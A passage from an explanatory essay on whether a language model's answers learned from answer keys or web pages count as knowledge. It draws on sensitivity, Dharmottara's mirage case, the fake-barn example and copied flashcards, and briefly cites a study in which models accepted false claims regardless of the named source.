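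The model's belief can track the fact by way of the key. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a condition called sensitivity, which some philosophers have proposed for knowledge. Someone's belief that p is sensitive if they would not believe p if p were false. If the person who wrote the key looked up the melting points, the key would have given a different answer had mercury been solid at room temperature, and the model would have formed a different belief. Someone who reads a thermometer tracks the temperature in the same way.

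This fails if the key's answer does not depend on the fact. For example, the writer might have wrongly thought tin was the liquid metal and meant to enter "C", but typed "B" by accident. The key is usually right, but here the model gets a true belief from it only because two errors cancelled out. The Indian philosopher Dharmottara described a similar case in about 770. A traveller sees a mirage, takes it for water, and on reaching the spot happens to find water under a rock. Most philosophers deny that someone in this position knew there was water there.

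Learning something from a good source may not be enough for knowledge if there are many bad sources around it. In a well-known example, Henry drives through a county full of fake barns that look real from the road. By chance he looks at the only real one and believes it is a barn. His belief is true and justified, but it seems to be luck that he was not looking at a fake. A model may be in a similar position if it learned an answer from an accurate page but would have accepted a false page just as readily. Slocum and colleagues' models accepted false claims about equally readily, regardless of which source the documents named.

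How much this matters depends on how common false pages are. For mercury they are probably rare, and a large model will have trained on many independent sources that agree. An obscure exam question may appear only in one set of flashcards that dozens of sites have copied. If the original card is wrong, so are the copies, so fifty copies support the answer no better than one. But more copies make the model more likely to memorize the answer, so it could firmly store an answer that came from a single careless person.

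Sensitivity doesn't help with mathematical answers such as "7", the number of integers n greater than 1 for which 2²⁴ is a perfect nth power. That number could not have been different, so there is no situation in which the proposition is false and the model still believes it. Even a belief taken from a key that someone filled in at random would meet the condition. For such answers it is better to ask whether the same method would give true beliefs about similar questions, as counting the divisors of the exponent would and copying from a random key would not.
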